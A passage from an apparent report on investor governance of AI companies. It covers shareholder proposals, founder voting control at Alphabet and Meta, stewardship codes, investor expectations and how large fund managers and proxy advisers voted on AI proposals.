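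The board oversight and water requests fell below even the 5% threshold. The misinformation request also falls short if Vancity's version counts as the same subject as Arjuna's. Alphabet could therefore leave all five out of its next proxy statement, but it may not do so, since it tried to exclude only one proposal in each of the past two years. Zevin's privacy request at Alphabet received 6.0% on its first vote and could return. The NLPC's request at Meta could also be excluded, while Amazon's climate request received more than 15% and is safer.

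Sponsors can rewrite a failed proposal around a new subject or submit it to a company where no one has tried it. But a campaign that depends on repeating the same request every year needs either rising support or a company willing to keep including the proposal in its proxy statement.

### Proposals on catastrophic risk

Shareholders voted on a total of 47 proposals at Alphabet from 2024 to 2026 and at Microsoft in 2024 and 2025. None was about catastrophic AI risk, loss of human control or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). No proposal on these subjects seems to have reached a vote at Meta, Amazon or Apple either.

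Open MIC headlined an article about the 2024 proposals "Existential Risks", but the article is about misinformation. Vancity's 2026 statement also mentions an "existential threat", but the threat is to the future of generative AI if people stop trusting it. SHARE's request on board oversight came nearest in substance to addressing the most severe dangers of AI, because a committee responsible for AI could have asked about those too. But SHARE's examples were discrimination, privacy, harmful content and similar problems.

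A sponsor could use Arjuna's and the NLPC's wording to ask for an annual report on the risks to the company and to public welfare if people lost control of its AI systems. The report could cover what tests the company runs before a release, who can stop a release, and how the company would know that its safeguards had failed. Judging by past votes, a more prescriptive proposal, such as one for a new committee or a limit on training, would probably get less support.

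Such a proposal would probably do better at Microsoft than at Alphabet. It would need 5% of the vote to qualify for a second attempt, and Alphabet's 2026 AI proposals received between 1.5% and 12.2%.

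## Founder control and the votes of outside shareholders

AI proposals win small percentages at Alphabet and Meta partly because the founders cast most of the votes. Both companies have Class B shares with ten votes each, and the founders hold nearly all of them. A proposal they oppose cannot pass, even if every other shareholder supports it.

### Votes per class

The share counts below come from Alphabet and from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), and the founders' voting power from Glass Lewis.

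| | Alphabet | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A, one vote each | 5.82 billion shares | 2.20 billion shares |
| Class B, ten votes each | 0.84 billion shares | 0.34 billion shares |
| Class C, no vote | 5.46 billion shares | None |
| Founders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Founders' part of all shares | 6.2% | 13.5% |
| Founders' part of all possible votes | 52.9% | 60.8% |
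| Founders' part of votes cast on proposals in 2026 | About 60% | About 69% |

The figure in the last row is higher than the one above it because many shareholders other than the founders don't vote. Brokers may not vote on shareholder proposals without their clients' instructions, and about 580 million votes at Alphabet went unused for that reason in 2026. The figure in the last row assumes that the founders voted all their shares.

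If every Alphabet vote not held by Page or Brin had gone to the same proposal in 2026, it would have won about 40%, short of the majority it needed.

Neither Page nor Brin alone has a majority of Alphabet's votes. By the company's count in April, Page has 27.4% and Brin has 25.3%. The 2026 request for one share, one vote received 3.85 billion votes, and Brin's 3.59 billion would have raised its share to about 60%. The training-data request would still have failed with Brin's support, at about 41%. A campaigner at Alphabet therefore has to persuade one founder and most of the other shareholders, while at Meta no request can pass without Zuckerberg's support.

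### Estimating outside support at Alphabet

Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so outsiders have to estimate how Class A holders voted. The usual method assumes that the holders of Class B shares cast all their votes against a shareholder proposal. Subtracting those votes from the total leaves the votes of Class A:

Class A support ≈ F / (T − B)

F is the number of votes in favour, T is all the votes cast, including abstentions, and B is the number of Class B votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* takes F and T from the company's Form 8-K. For the training-data request:

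1. Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes, of which 1,511 million were in favour. The certified result was therefore 1,511 / 12,370, or 12.2%.

2. The 835.8 million Class B shares carry 8,358 million votes.

3. Removing them leaves 12,370 − 8,358 = 4,012 million votes.

4. Support among Class A holders was about 1,511 / 4,012, or 38%.

The same steps turn the 31.1% for one share, one vote into 3,847 / 4,012, or about 96%.

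### Why 38% is an upper bound

If some Class B holders did not vote, step 3 subtracts votes that were never in the total, which makes the remainder too small and the percentage too high. If some of them voted in favour, the method counts their votes as Class A support, which also raises the percentage. Class A support for the training-data request was therefore at most 38%.

The error could matter because some Class B holders are not insiders. Alphabet's directors and executives own 92.2% of the class. The company does not name the owners of the other 65 million shares, which carry about 654 million votes. If all of those owners had supported the training-data request, Class A support would have been only 21%. That is an extreme case, since they would have had to favor the request far more than other shareholders did.

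A second calculation removes only the votes of directors and executives, about 7,706 million, and treats everyone else as an outside shareholder. It still assumes that every insider voted against both proposals, but it doesn't require guessing how anyone else voted. Support is then 32% for the training-data request and 82% for one share, one vote.

### The same calculation at Meta

The estimate is more reliable at Meta, because Zuckerberg owns 99.8% of the Class B shares and the company reports how many were present. According to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), 342.3 million of the 342.4 million Class B shares were present at the May 2026 meeting. The main uncertainty is therefore whether Zuckerberg followed the board's advice to vote against every shareholder proposal, and it would be surprising if he hadn't.

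The table compares the certified 2026 results with estimates that leave out Class B shares. A dash means the request was not on that company's ballot.

| Request | Alphabet, certified | Alphabet, Class A | Meta, certified | Meta, Class A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One share, one vote | 31.1% | 96% | 26.5% | 85% |
| Results by share class | – | – | 20.1% | 65% |
| Use of data to train AI | 12.2% | 38% | 10.2% | 33% |
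| Misinformation from generative AI | 9.3% | 29% | – | – |
| Climate goals and data centres | 7.3% | 23% | 6.9% | 22% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | – | – | 6.6% | 21% |
| Board oversight of AI | 3.7% | 11% | – | – |

None of the AI requests in 2026 won a majority of Class A votes, so founder control did not change the outcome of any of them, although it had done so in 2024. The Illinois State Treasurer's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) estimates that about 53% of Meta's Class A votes in 2024 supported a report on misinformation from generative AI. The certified figure across both share classes was about 17%. Alphabet's misinformation request won 17.6% in 2024, which would also have been slightly more than half of the Class A votes if turnout and Class B holdings were similar to those in 2026.

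The founders' votes also make changes in opinion look smaller than they are. A proposal that only Class A holders support cannot win more than about 32% of the vote at Alphabet or 31% at Meta. In the certified results, support for the misinformation request at Alphabet fell about 8 percentage points, from 17.6% to 9.3%, but among Class A holders it fell about 25 points.

Founder control makes the SEC's rule on repeat proposals much harder to satisfy. A proposal that has been voted on twice needs 15% support to qualify for resubmission, which at Alphabet's 2026 turnout would have required about 46% of the Class A votes. The training-data request fell short, although it had at least as much outside support as the most popular AI proposal at Microsoft, which won 27.5%.

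### Voting against directors

Outside shareholders who cannot pass a proposal can still vote against the directors. In director elections and other votes where the board recommends voting in favour, subtracting the Class B votes from the votes in favour gives a lower bound on outside support.

John Hennessy, who chairs Alphabet's board and its nominating committee, won 85% of the vote in 2026, but only about 54% without Class B shares. Excluding those shares also lowers support in the advisory vote on executive pay from 81% to about 41%, or to 49% if the other Class B holders count as outside shareholders. At Meta, corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* estimated that John Elkann, the chief executive of the investment company Exor, won 82.7% overall but only 44.6% without Zuckerberg's shares. Elkann had attended fewer than 75% of the meetings he was expected at, but this is probably only part of the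 explanation, because Dana White had also fallen below 75% and won an estimated 72.5% without Zuckerberg's shares.

A director at Alphabet who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, but the founders' votes count towards that majority, and the board may refuse the resignation. A large vote against a director is therefore a reprimand. Shareholders do not give reasons on the ballot, so a vote against Hennessy over AI looks the same as one from a shareholder who thought he had served too long.

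Outside shareholders do not seem to be using Alphabet's director elections to complain about AI. Roger Ferguson chairs the Risk and Compliance Committee, which Alphabet cites when investors ask who oversees AI risks, and he won about 95% of the Class A vote. A campaign against him would be new, but its organisers would have to explain their reasons publicly before the meeting so that the board could tell why shareholders had voted against him.

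### Asking for results by share class

The Illinois State Treasurer and a Schroders fund asked Meta to publish separate voting results for each class of shares from 2027. PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta* records that an earlier version of the proposal won 17.1% of the vote in 2024. Support rose to 20.1% in 2026. Among outside shareholders, it rose from about 55% to about 65%.

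US rules do not require this disclosure, but the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large investors, recommends it. The Illinois State Treasurer named four companies that already provide it, among them Duluth Trading and Power Corporation of Canada, and noted that Nike does this for director elections.

Meta replied that few companies with several share classes report results separately for each class, and that shareholders can already interpret the results because they know how many Class B shares Zuckerberg owns. This is a fair point at Meta, where subtracting his votes gives a nearly exact result for outside shareholders, but people who do the calculation do not always agree. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan calculated that 88% of outside shareholders supported one share, one vote at Meta in 2025, while the Treasurer's figure was 82%. Glass Lewis described support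 for the 2026 request for separate results as close to a majority, although the company's own numbers imply about 65%.

Official figures on outside shareholders' votes would do more good at Alphabet, where estimates of their support for a single proposal can range from 21% to 38%. A company could then no longer present a 10% result as a general lack of interest when a third of its outside shareholders had voted in favour, though those shareholders would have no more power than before.

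### Proposing one share, one vote

NorthStar's pension plan files a request at both companies for the board to begin moving to one vote per share, which could take seven years. Mercy Investment Services, which invests for a Catholic order, joined the request at Alphabet. Alphabet's request won 30.7% of the vote in 2023, according to Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), and 31.1% in 2026. Support has little room to grow because nearly all Class A votes are already cast in favor.

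Even a majority vote would only be advisory. Under Delaware law, a company that wants to take votes away from a class of shares also needs that class's approval, so the founders would have to agree to give up their own control. NorthStar reminded Alphabet's shareholders that insiders had used their extra votes to create the non-voting Class C shares over the opposition of other shareholders. Alphabet now pays employees in Class C shares, so it can issue stock every year without reducing the founders' voting power.

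Equal voting might not lead to safer AI. It would transfer control from the founders to large fund managers, and most of Alphabet's Class A votes went against every AI proposal in 2026. Investors worried about lost sales could also overrule a founder who wanted to delay a dangerous model. The strongest case for equal voting is that it would make the board answerable to more people, but that would make AI safer only if enough of them care about safety.

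### Selling

Selling Alphabet's shares would have little effect on its ability to build AI. A low share price hurts companies that need to raise money by issuing stock, but Alphabet's operations brought in $164.7 billion of cash in 2025. It spent $91.4 billion on data centres and other capital projects, and used $45.7 billion to buy back its own shares.

The founders have a financial reason to care about the share price. At the average price in March 2026, about $298, Page and Brin's shares were worth roughly $220 billion, so a 1% fall would have cost them more than $2 billion. Employees who receive stock would also lose money, and rivals might find them easier to hire. But Broccardo and colleagues argue that buyers who don't share the sellers' concerns would partly reverse any fall. Class C holders have no votes to lose, so they give up less influence by selling than Class A holders do.

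### The founders' defence

Page and Brin told investors in 2004, when Google went public, that they wanted a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons". Alphabet's board still defends the structure on those grounds, arguing that it protects managers from short-term pressure and lets them make large investments, and citing the company's early work on AI. Meta's board makes a similar argument and says studies have found that companies with several share classes do not perform worse.

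Alphabet's returns give this defence some support. Its shareholders earned a total return of about 204% over the three years to the end of 2025, placing it in the top tenth of the S&P 100, a list of very large US companies. But one company's success is not enough to show that its voting structure was the cause, and Microsoft, which has one vote per share, has also become one of the world's most valuable companies.

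Founder control could help or harm safety. A founder with a majority of the votes could hold back a profitable model for a year without losing the company, while a chief executive at an ordinary company might lose their job for doing so. Anthropic's founders have similar protection through their Class F share. But the founder can just as easily release a model over everyone's objections. Alphabet's board describes the benefit as freedom to take "calculated risks" in pursuit of long-term returns.

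### Companies where each share has one vote

Amazon, Apple and Microsoft give every share one vote, so a low result at these companies reflects what their shareholders think, or at least how their fund managers vote. The 2026 request on climate goals and data centres won 18.4% at Amazon, compared with about 23% of the Class A vote at Alphabet and 22% at Meta. Founder control therefore accounts for the whole gap between Amazon's result and the certified results of about 7% at Alphabet and Meta.

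The training-data requests show a different pattern. One won 13.4% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2025, far below the 38% and 33% estimated for Alphabet and Meta. Investors may trust Microsoft more with data, since NorthStar and other sponsors can cite many privacy fines and lawsuits against Meta. They may also vote more freely when a proposal has no chance of passing, or use it to protest against the founders' control. If they do either, the estimates overstate how many of them would back the request if their votes could decide it.

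Founder control does not explain the defeat of the Alphabet shareholder proposal on board oversight of AI. The proposal won only about 11% of the Class A vote, so it would have failed by a wide margin under any voting structure.

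## Stewardship codes and what investors ask of companies on AI

Shareholder votes are the most visible form of engagement, but large investors also press companies in letters and private meetings. In Britain and several other countries, a stewardship code describes how they should do this. Since 2023 some investors have also published lists of what they expect companies to do about AI.

### How a stewardship code works

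A stewardship code is a set of principles on how institutional investors should monitor and question the companies they invest in, and how they should vote their shares. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditing and corporate governance, introduced Britain's code in 2010, and the latest version took effect on 1 January 2026. *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025) defines stewardship as looking after capital responsibly to create "long-term sustainable value" for the people it belongs to.

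Investors choose whether to sign. LexisNexis' *FRC announces final UK Stewardship Code 2020 signatories ahead of 2026 transition* counted 291 signatories with £57.3 trillion under management. They included 197 asset managers, 75 asset owners such as pension funds, and 19 service providers such as proxy advisers. The FRC's *How to report on the UK Stewardship Code 2026* explains the process:

1. The investor applies with two documents. One describes its policies, staff and conflicts of interest, and needs renewing at least every four years. The other covers what the investor did over the past twelve months and what came of it.

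2. The FRC assesses the application. If it accepts the investor, it adds the name to a public list, and the investor must put its report on its website.

3. The investor submits a new activity report every year, and the FRC assesses that too.

The FRC calls this approach "apply and explain". Under the engagement principle, for example, an investor explains how it chose the issues it raised, what it wanted from companies, what progress it made and, if it escalated, why. Under the voting principle, it links to its voting record and gives reasons for some of its votes.

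The FRC judges how well an investor reports on its stewardship, not whether it voted the right way. An investor that submits a poor report can lose its place on the list of signatories. In 2026, however, existing signatories will stay on the list as long as they submit a report. If the FRC thinks one of them would normally fail, it will contact the investor to explain its concerns, according to its *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Factsheet*.

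The 2026 revision of the UK Stewardship Code was meant to reduce paperwork, and it also gave investors more freedom. Linklaters' *UK FRC's streamlined Stewardship Code 2026 redefines long-term sustainable value* explains that shareholders now decide for themselves what long-term sustainable value means. Actuarial Post's *The Stewardship Code 2026 and what it means for signatories* warns that clients may no longer be able to treat a manager's signature as a sign of ability.

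### Whether the codes name AI

The UK Code names climate change among the issues signatories should consider but does not mention AI. AI could still fall under the second principle, which covers market-wide and systemic risks. The FRC describes these as risks that investors cannot reduce by diversifying, and an AI catastrophe would be one. A signatory worried about such a catastrophe could press AI developers, argue for regulation and report on both. But each signatory identifies its own systemic risks, so another could meet the principle by writing only about climate change and inflation.

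The six principles of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) do not mention AI either. They deal with environmental, social and governance issues in general, and PRI describes them as "voluntary and aspirational". Thomas Abrams, PRI's head of human rights, social and governance issues, wrote in 2026 that "new principles may well be needed" as AI matures, but that investors already have enough to start with. He advises them to ask which AI systems a company uses, who on the board oversees them, and how the company spots and escalates problems.

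Some PRI members may be more worried about AI than the PRI's principles suggest. In a poll at its twentieth-anniversary event in London, 66% of respondents thought AI carried at least as much downside risk as climate change over the next five years, according to Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams. Attendees are hardly typical investors, though.

Other bodies have put AI into separate guidance. In its engagement guide, the International Corporate Governance Network (ICGN), an investor-led body, expects companies to "effectively navigate AI-related challenges whilst maximising the benefits of AI integration". The trade association for British pension funds updated its voting guidelines on AI in 2025, according to Professional Pensions' *PLSA updates stewardship and voting guidelines to reflect changing environment*.

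### What investors expect of companies

Individual investors have been much more specific. Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held $2.1 trillion according to Chief Investment Officer's *World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management*. In August 2023, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho's *Responsible artificial intelligence* set out what the firm wanted from boards. Legal & General, a large British asset manager, published its own list that October. Railpen, which looks after about £34 billion for Britain's railway pension schemes, wrote *Achieving effective AI governance* in 2025 with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability. Royal London Asset Management's *Sustainable and Ethical AI Investor Expectations* (2026) lists fifteen demands for companies that build AI and nine for companies that use it.

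The table compares them. Legal & General's demands and some of Railpen's come from *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a survey by Majority Action, a US shareholder campaign group.

| Investor | Board accountability | Risk assessment | Transparency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norges Bank | The whole board is accountable and needs enough expertise for the risks | Study the system's limits and what would happen if it failed; regular independent audits | Explain how the company designed, trained and tested its systems |
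| Legal & General | A named director or committee, with training at least once a year | Safety assessments throughout a product's life; consider outside assessors for high-risk systems | Tell customers when they are dealing with AI and give them a way to complain |
| Railpen | Directors with relevant expertise; consider a separate committee | Identify and manage risks, and consult the people affected | Report publicly on AI |
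| Royal London | Board oversight, an ethics or risk committee, and an executive responsible for high-risk systems | Tests for each system and human rights impact assessments | Publish each product's risks, limits and unsuitable uses |

Norges Bank wants "effective human oversight and control", and Royal London asks for human review of high-risk uses. *The AI challenge*, from the British pension provider Scottish Widows, makes a similar demand for "high-impact use cases". Legal & General expects the board and relevant managers to be able to describe an AI system's inputs, processes and outputs. That expectation is hard to meet for a company that trains large models, and Tangen and Smith Ihenacho accept that AI becomes harder to explain as models grow more complex.

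The investors differ more in where they direct their effort. Royal London gives the environment and ethics equal weight, so eight of its fifteen demands on developers concern energy, water, emissions and the communities around data centres. One is that they match all the electricity they use for AI with carbon-free power hour by hour. The US asset manager Federated Hermes concentrates on smaller software companies, because their managers are easier to reach and they decide how customers will use AI. The pension fund for California's teachers questioned executives at 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effect on jobs in industries such as retail, restaurants and health care.

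None of these investors wants companies to avoid AI. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023) quoted Nicolai Tangen, the Norwegian fund's chief executive, as saying that a company that did not engage with AI would show its managers to be "complete morons". Investors in thousands of companies expect AI to raise profits, and they mostly treat good governance as a way to protect that gain.

### When investors say they will vote against directors

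San Francisco's public employee pension fund and Vermont's pension commission say they may oppose the directors responsible for AI oversight. San Francisco will generally do so only if there is evidence that poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders, and Vermont's policy has a similar condition. Majority Action found no mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds.

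Railpen goes further by considering harm to people outside the company. It will consider voting against the responsible director if a company falls short of Railpen's expectations and there is evidence of "egregious social impact and inadequate governance". It will also consider supporting shareholder proposals on subjects such as misinformation and board oversight of AI.

All three policies apply only after harm has occurred. This makes sense for biased hiring software, because a vote after the first scandal can help prevent the next one, but a vote after a catastrophe would come too late. An investor worried about catastrophic risk would need to base votes on missing safeguards, such as a developer's failure to say who can stop a release.

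### Catastrophic risk and frontier safety policies

Neither Norges Bank's document nor Royal London's mentions catastrophic AI risk or frontier safety policies, in which developers of the most advanced models say which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Royal London cites the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for severe risks, but only for its research on jobs. Railpen says in its foreword that its report covers the short and medium term because AI's long-term risks are "virtually unknown", and it promises to monitor later developments.

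Investors' demands focus on how companies use AI partly because they are addressed to so many companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owned shares in 9,200 companies in 2023, and nearly all of them use AI that somebody else built. Demands about bias, privacy and complaints apply to a bank or a retailer, while a demand about dangerous capabilities would apply to only a handful of developers.

Several existing demands could nonetheless cover catastrophic risk with little rewriting. The first two in the table come from Norges Bank, and the others come from the discussion guide of an investor coalition that the World Benchmarking Alliance organises. The right-hand column shows what each might require of a company that trains the most advanced models.

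| Existing demand | What it could mean for a frontier developer |
| --- | --- |
| Extra controls on systems that pose "particularly severe risks" | Publish the level of dangerous capability at which the company would hold a model back |
| Independent verification and regular audits | Let outside evaluators test a model before release |
| An AI governance body able to veto products | Name the people who can stop a release, and say when they have used that power |
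| Evidence of effective red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system fail | Report whether testers could get the model to help with a biological weapon or evade its overseers |

An investor could raise any of these points at its next meeting with Alphabet or Microsoft and truthfully say it was applying a published policy. That matters in the United States, where Majority Action reports that political scrutiny and narrow readings of investors' legal duties have discouraged large managers from taking up new causes.

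### How a private engagement works

The World Benchmarking Alliance is a non-profit organisation that scores companies on their contribution to the United Nations' development goals. In September 2022 it launched a group now called the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, with 32 investors managing $6.9 trillion. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, and 14 civil society groups. The Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes in unusual detail how such a coalition works.

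The $11.3 trillion is the total the members manage, and only part of it is invested in the companies they contact. Amundi, Candriam, Fidelity International and Boston Common lead the group, which also includes Schroders, HSBC's asset manager, Royal London and Scottish Widows. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Norges Bank are not listed as members.

1. **Choosing companies.** The Alliance assesses what 200 technology companies disclose about AI, and the coalition picks its targets from them. It began with 44 and later raised the number to 81. It chose companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, including chipmakers and telephone operators. OpenAI and Anthropic, both private at the time, were not among them.

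2. **Setting a request.** In the first phase the coalition asked every company for one thing, a published set of ethical AI principles. Anyone could check whether a company had done it.

3. **Making contact.** Small groups of investors write to a company and ask for a meeting. They usually reach its investor relations staff, who may bring in specialists or keep them out of reach. Microsoft let members speak to its chief responsible AI officer.

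4. **Setting milestones.** In the second phase, which began in 2024, the coalition added requests that build on the principles. Companies should show who oversees AI, how they put the principles into practice, and how they assess the effects on human rights. Its guide breaks these down further, for instance into training for the board, tests of whether safeguards work, and a published summary of each impact assessment.

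5. **Recording progress.** Members report on their talks, share the results on a common platform and meet every quarter. The Alliance updates its assessments from time to time, so members can compare what a company says in private with what it has published.

6. **Escalating.** If a company does not answer, investors can ask to speak to the board, name the company publicly, file a shareholder proposal or vote against management.

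Members mostly take the last step as individual investors. Thematics Asset Management announced before Alphabet's 2025 meeting that it would support the request for a report on AI training data, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Three other members, Vancity, Zevin and SHARE, filed proposals at Alphabet in 2026. The Alliance advises investors and campaign groups to work in parallel instead of coordinating directly, because regulators hostile to collective pressure could make joint campaigns backfire.

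A proposal can also restart talks. *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Makinde and Lee, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO filed requests for AI transparency reports at Disney and Comcast in 2024 and withdrew both after reaching an agreement with each company.

### Which companies answered

The coalition published results for 76 companies in December 2025. The total includes companies in other industries, such as retail and entertainment.

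| Group | Approached | Responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and electronics | 20 | 16 |
| Telecoms | 20 | 15 |
| Software and platforms | 17 | 10 |
| All companies | 76 | 52 |

The 68% response rate makes the coalition look more influential than it was. A bare acknowledgement counts as a response, and only 31 companies agreed to a meeting. The Alliance lists Alphabet and Amazon as having responded, but complains elsewhere in the report that neither went beyond a cursory acknowledgement. Of the largest US cloud and platform companies, only Microsoft held a substantive dialogue. The Alliance lists Apple, Meta and Nvidia as non-respondents.

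The companies that matter most for advanced AI were therefore among the hardest to reach. Size probably explains part of this. A mid-sized chipmaker may want to please a group of European fund managers, while Alphabet may have less reason to, since its founders are in control and it has plenty of cash. The Alliance found a similar pattern across the whole list. Companies that spoke only to investors had about half the average revenue of those that engaged only with the Alliance's research.

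The first request appeared to succeed. Within about eighteen months, 19 of the original 44 companies had published their first AI principles. Some privately told the coalition that its pressure had prompted or hastened the decision, though it is harder to show how many would have published principles anyway.

Progress on the harder requests was mixed. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of companies with a committee or similar body overseeing AI rose from 19 to 41 out of 200. But among companies with AI principles, the share whose principles mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%. Few published human rights impact assessments of their AI, and the Alliance's next study of the same sector still found little information about them, according to Sustainable Investor.

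### Asking for documents and enforcing the answers

One fair criticism is that investors mostly ask for documents, which a company can publish without changing anything. Nintendo failed the coalition's first request because it had published no AI policy, although it has publicly chosen to keep new generative AI tools out of its game design. Google would still pass a test that required only a set of AI principles, even though it removed its exclusions on weapons and surveillance in 2025.

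Investors also rarely enforce their demands. ISS research cited by Abrams found that only about 8% of more than 3,000 US-listed companies disclosed any board oversight of AI. An investor that strictly enforced the demand for board accountability would have to oppose directors at about nine in ten of them. Investors avoid this by treating the demand as a topic for discussion, which leaves companies free to ignore it. Outsiders can seldom tell how hard an investor pushed, because the talks are private and the UK Code lets signatories keep details of individual cases confidential.

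Investors reply that disclosure has to come first. They cannot judge a safeguard they know nothing about, and they can later hold a company to a commitment it has published. Human rights campaigners did this at Microsoft when they compared the company's stated checks with press reports about its Israeli military contract. The coalition's move from principles to implementation follows the same reasoning. The Alliance calls principles a "safe" disclosure that is only a start, and it now says escalation will be essential, including shareholder proposals and naming companies that do not respond.

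Railpen argues that good governance prepares companies for risks nobody can yet describe. Its staff are rarely AI experts, but they know how a well-run board handles an unfamiliar danger and can compare many companies. This is a good reason to ask companies who is responsible for AI. The argument is weaker for frontier developers, because investors would also need to know whether the developers' tests are good enough, and a well-organised committee could approve a poor test.

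Tangen and Smith Ihenacho of Norges Bank also support comprehensive regulation and global accountability, and Railpen encourages investors to lobby for responsible AI policies. A law could bind companies that ignore investors' letters, as well as private laboratories whose shares most funds cannot buy. But investors have made little use of this route. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams found them largely absent when governments met in Geneva for the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance.

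## How large fund managers and proxy advisers vote on AI proposals

There is little public record of private talks, but US funds must publish how they voted. Their records show that the largest American managers opposed nearly every AI proposal, while most European managers supported the majority of them.

### Who casts the votes

People who own shares through a pension or an index fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager, so BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. According to BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026), its clients held about $8.9 trillion of listed shares in June 2026, and clients with more than three quarters of those assets left the voting to its index stewardship team. The team has just over 60 professionals and voted on 154,110 proposals in a year, roughly 2,500 per person. Shareholders submitted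 only 982 of those proposals.

Since none of the three mentions AI in its voting policy, each judges AI proposals by general rules. BlackRock asks whether a proposal addresses a risk that could affect the company's long-term financial performance, and opposes proposals that it thinks micromanage the company. Vanguard stresses in its 2026 policies that its staff do not dictate companies' strategy, according to Georgeson's *2026 Vanguard US Policy Updates*. An AI catastrophe would hurt financial performance, but a sponsor would have to persuade these managers that a catastrophe was likely enough to matter and that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

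### Votes on named AI proposals

*Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025) covers the votes of 35 managers on 15 AI proposals between December 2023 and February 2025. The table shows seven of the proposals. Outside support excludes votes by founders, other insiders and strategic investors, and a dash means Stewart and Meng found no vote.

| Proposal | Outside support | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street | Fidelity (US) | Norges Bank | Legal & General |
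| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta 2024, misinformation | 54% | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alphabet 2024, AI-driven advertising | 48% | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netflix 2024, use of AI | 43% | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apple 2024, use of AI | 38% | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft 2024, training data | 36% | No | No | Abstained | – | No | Yes |
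| Alphabet 2024, board oversight | 19% | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Amazon 2024, new board committee | 11% | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| All 15 proposals | 30% on average | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three largest managers probably decided the results at Netflix, Apple and Microsoft, where no founder controls the vote. The proposals fell short of a majority by about 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, respectively. If the three managers together cast even 15% of the votes, all three proposals would have passed had they switched to yes.

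BlackRock's one vote in favour was for an independent assessment of how Alphabet's AI-driven advertising affects human rights. BlackRock said its support might speed up Alphabet's progress. Nine days earlier it had opposed almost the same request at Meta because it thought Meta already disclosed enough. J.P. Morgan backed the request at Meta and opposed the one at Alphabet. Sponsors can't easily use a manager's general policy to predict how it will vote.

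The 20 American managers supported 30% of the AI proposals on average, compared with 77% for the 15 European ones. Nationality does not fully explain how they voted, since MFS, an American manager, backed 9 of the 11 proposals it voted on. Fidelity backed 8 of 10, but Geode, which runs Fidelity's index funds, backed only 4 of 11. That difference fits the argument that index managers earn too little from engagement to have much reason to challenge companies, although Northern Trust, which also runs large index funds, was more supportive.

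Norges Bank was one of the least supportive European investors, though it backed nine more proposals than Vanguard or State Street. In 2023 and 2024, it voted for proposals asking Microsoft to report on misinformation. It voted against requests about training data at Microsoft and Apple because it saw no significant gap in how the companies handled that risk. It also opposed both proposals to change how a board oversees AI.

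American public pension funds have done more through meetings and policies, like those of San Francisco and Vermont. According to Majority Action, Connecticut's fund has asked companies how AI is affecting jobs, under the heading "Just AI Transition".

### Why managers vote no

The most common reason for opposing AI proposals is that they duplicate what the company already does. BlackRock opposed 317 of the 318 environmental and social proposals it voted on worldwide between July 2025 and June 2026. In 161 cases, one of its reasons was that the company already had a process for the risk. Legal & General opposed the 2024 misinformation request at Microsoft because it considered the company a leader in disclosure. Aviva, a British manager, supported the same request because Microsoft reported too little about whether its measures worked.

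Managers also object that proposals are too prescriptive or would expose commercial secrets. BlackRock thought the Netflix proposal was unclear, too prescriptive or not a matter for shareholders. Schroders worried that Netflix might have to reveal sensitive information. Neither objection fits the text well, since the proposal asked only for a report and let Netflix leave out anything proprietary. Aberdeen, another British manager, voted in favour because it thought the wording gave the company enough discretion.

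Other managers trust the board to organise its own work. Schroders and Legal & General opposed the 2024 request to make Alphabet's Audit Committee responsible for AI because they thought the existing oversight was adequate, but Aviva supported the request because it would have made particular directors accountable without creating a new body.

Stewart and Meng found no manager that opposed a proposal because it thought AI was not a material issue. The closest case was Schroders, which saw no material near-term risk to workers from automation at the restaurant chain Chipotle. Sponsors therefore seem to have persuaded most managers that AI matters, but not that companies are handling it badly.

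A proposal on catastrophic risk would face the duplication objection at once, because the main developers already publish safety frameworks.

### How ISS and Glass Lewis decide

The two largest proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, each base their recommendations on a standard "benchmark" policy and also sell alternatives for clients with particular priorities.

Glass Lewis added AI to its benchmark policy for the 2025 season. It expects boards to understand the risks of AI and disclose who oversees them, but it generally makes no recommendation on that basis unless poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders, in which case it may recommend voting against the directors responsible. San Francisco's pension fund uses almost the same wording in its own policy, which suggests an adviser can influence investors through the rules it drafts as well as its recommendations.

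Few large companies fully meet the expectation. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) reported Glass Lewis' review of the S&P 100's 2025 proxy statements.

| Disclosure | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Board oversight of AI | 54% |
| An AI policy or a clear account of its principles | 45% |
| Both | 28% |

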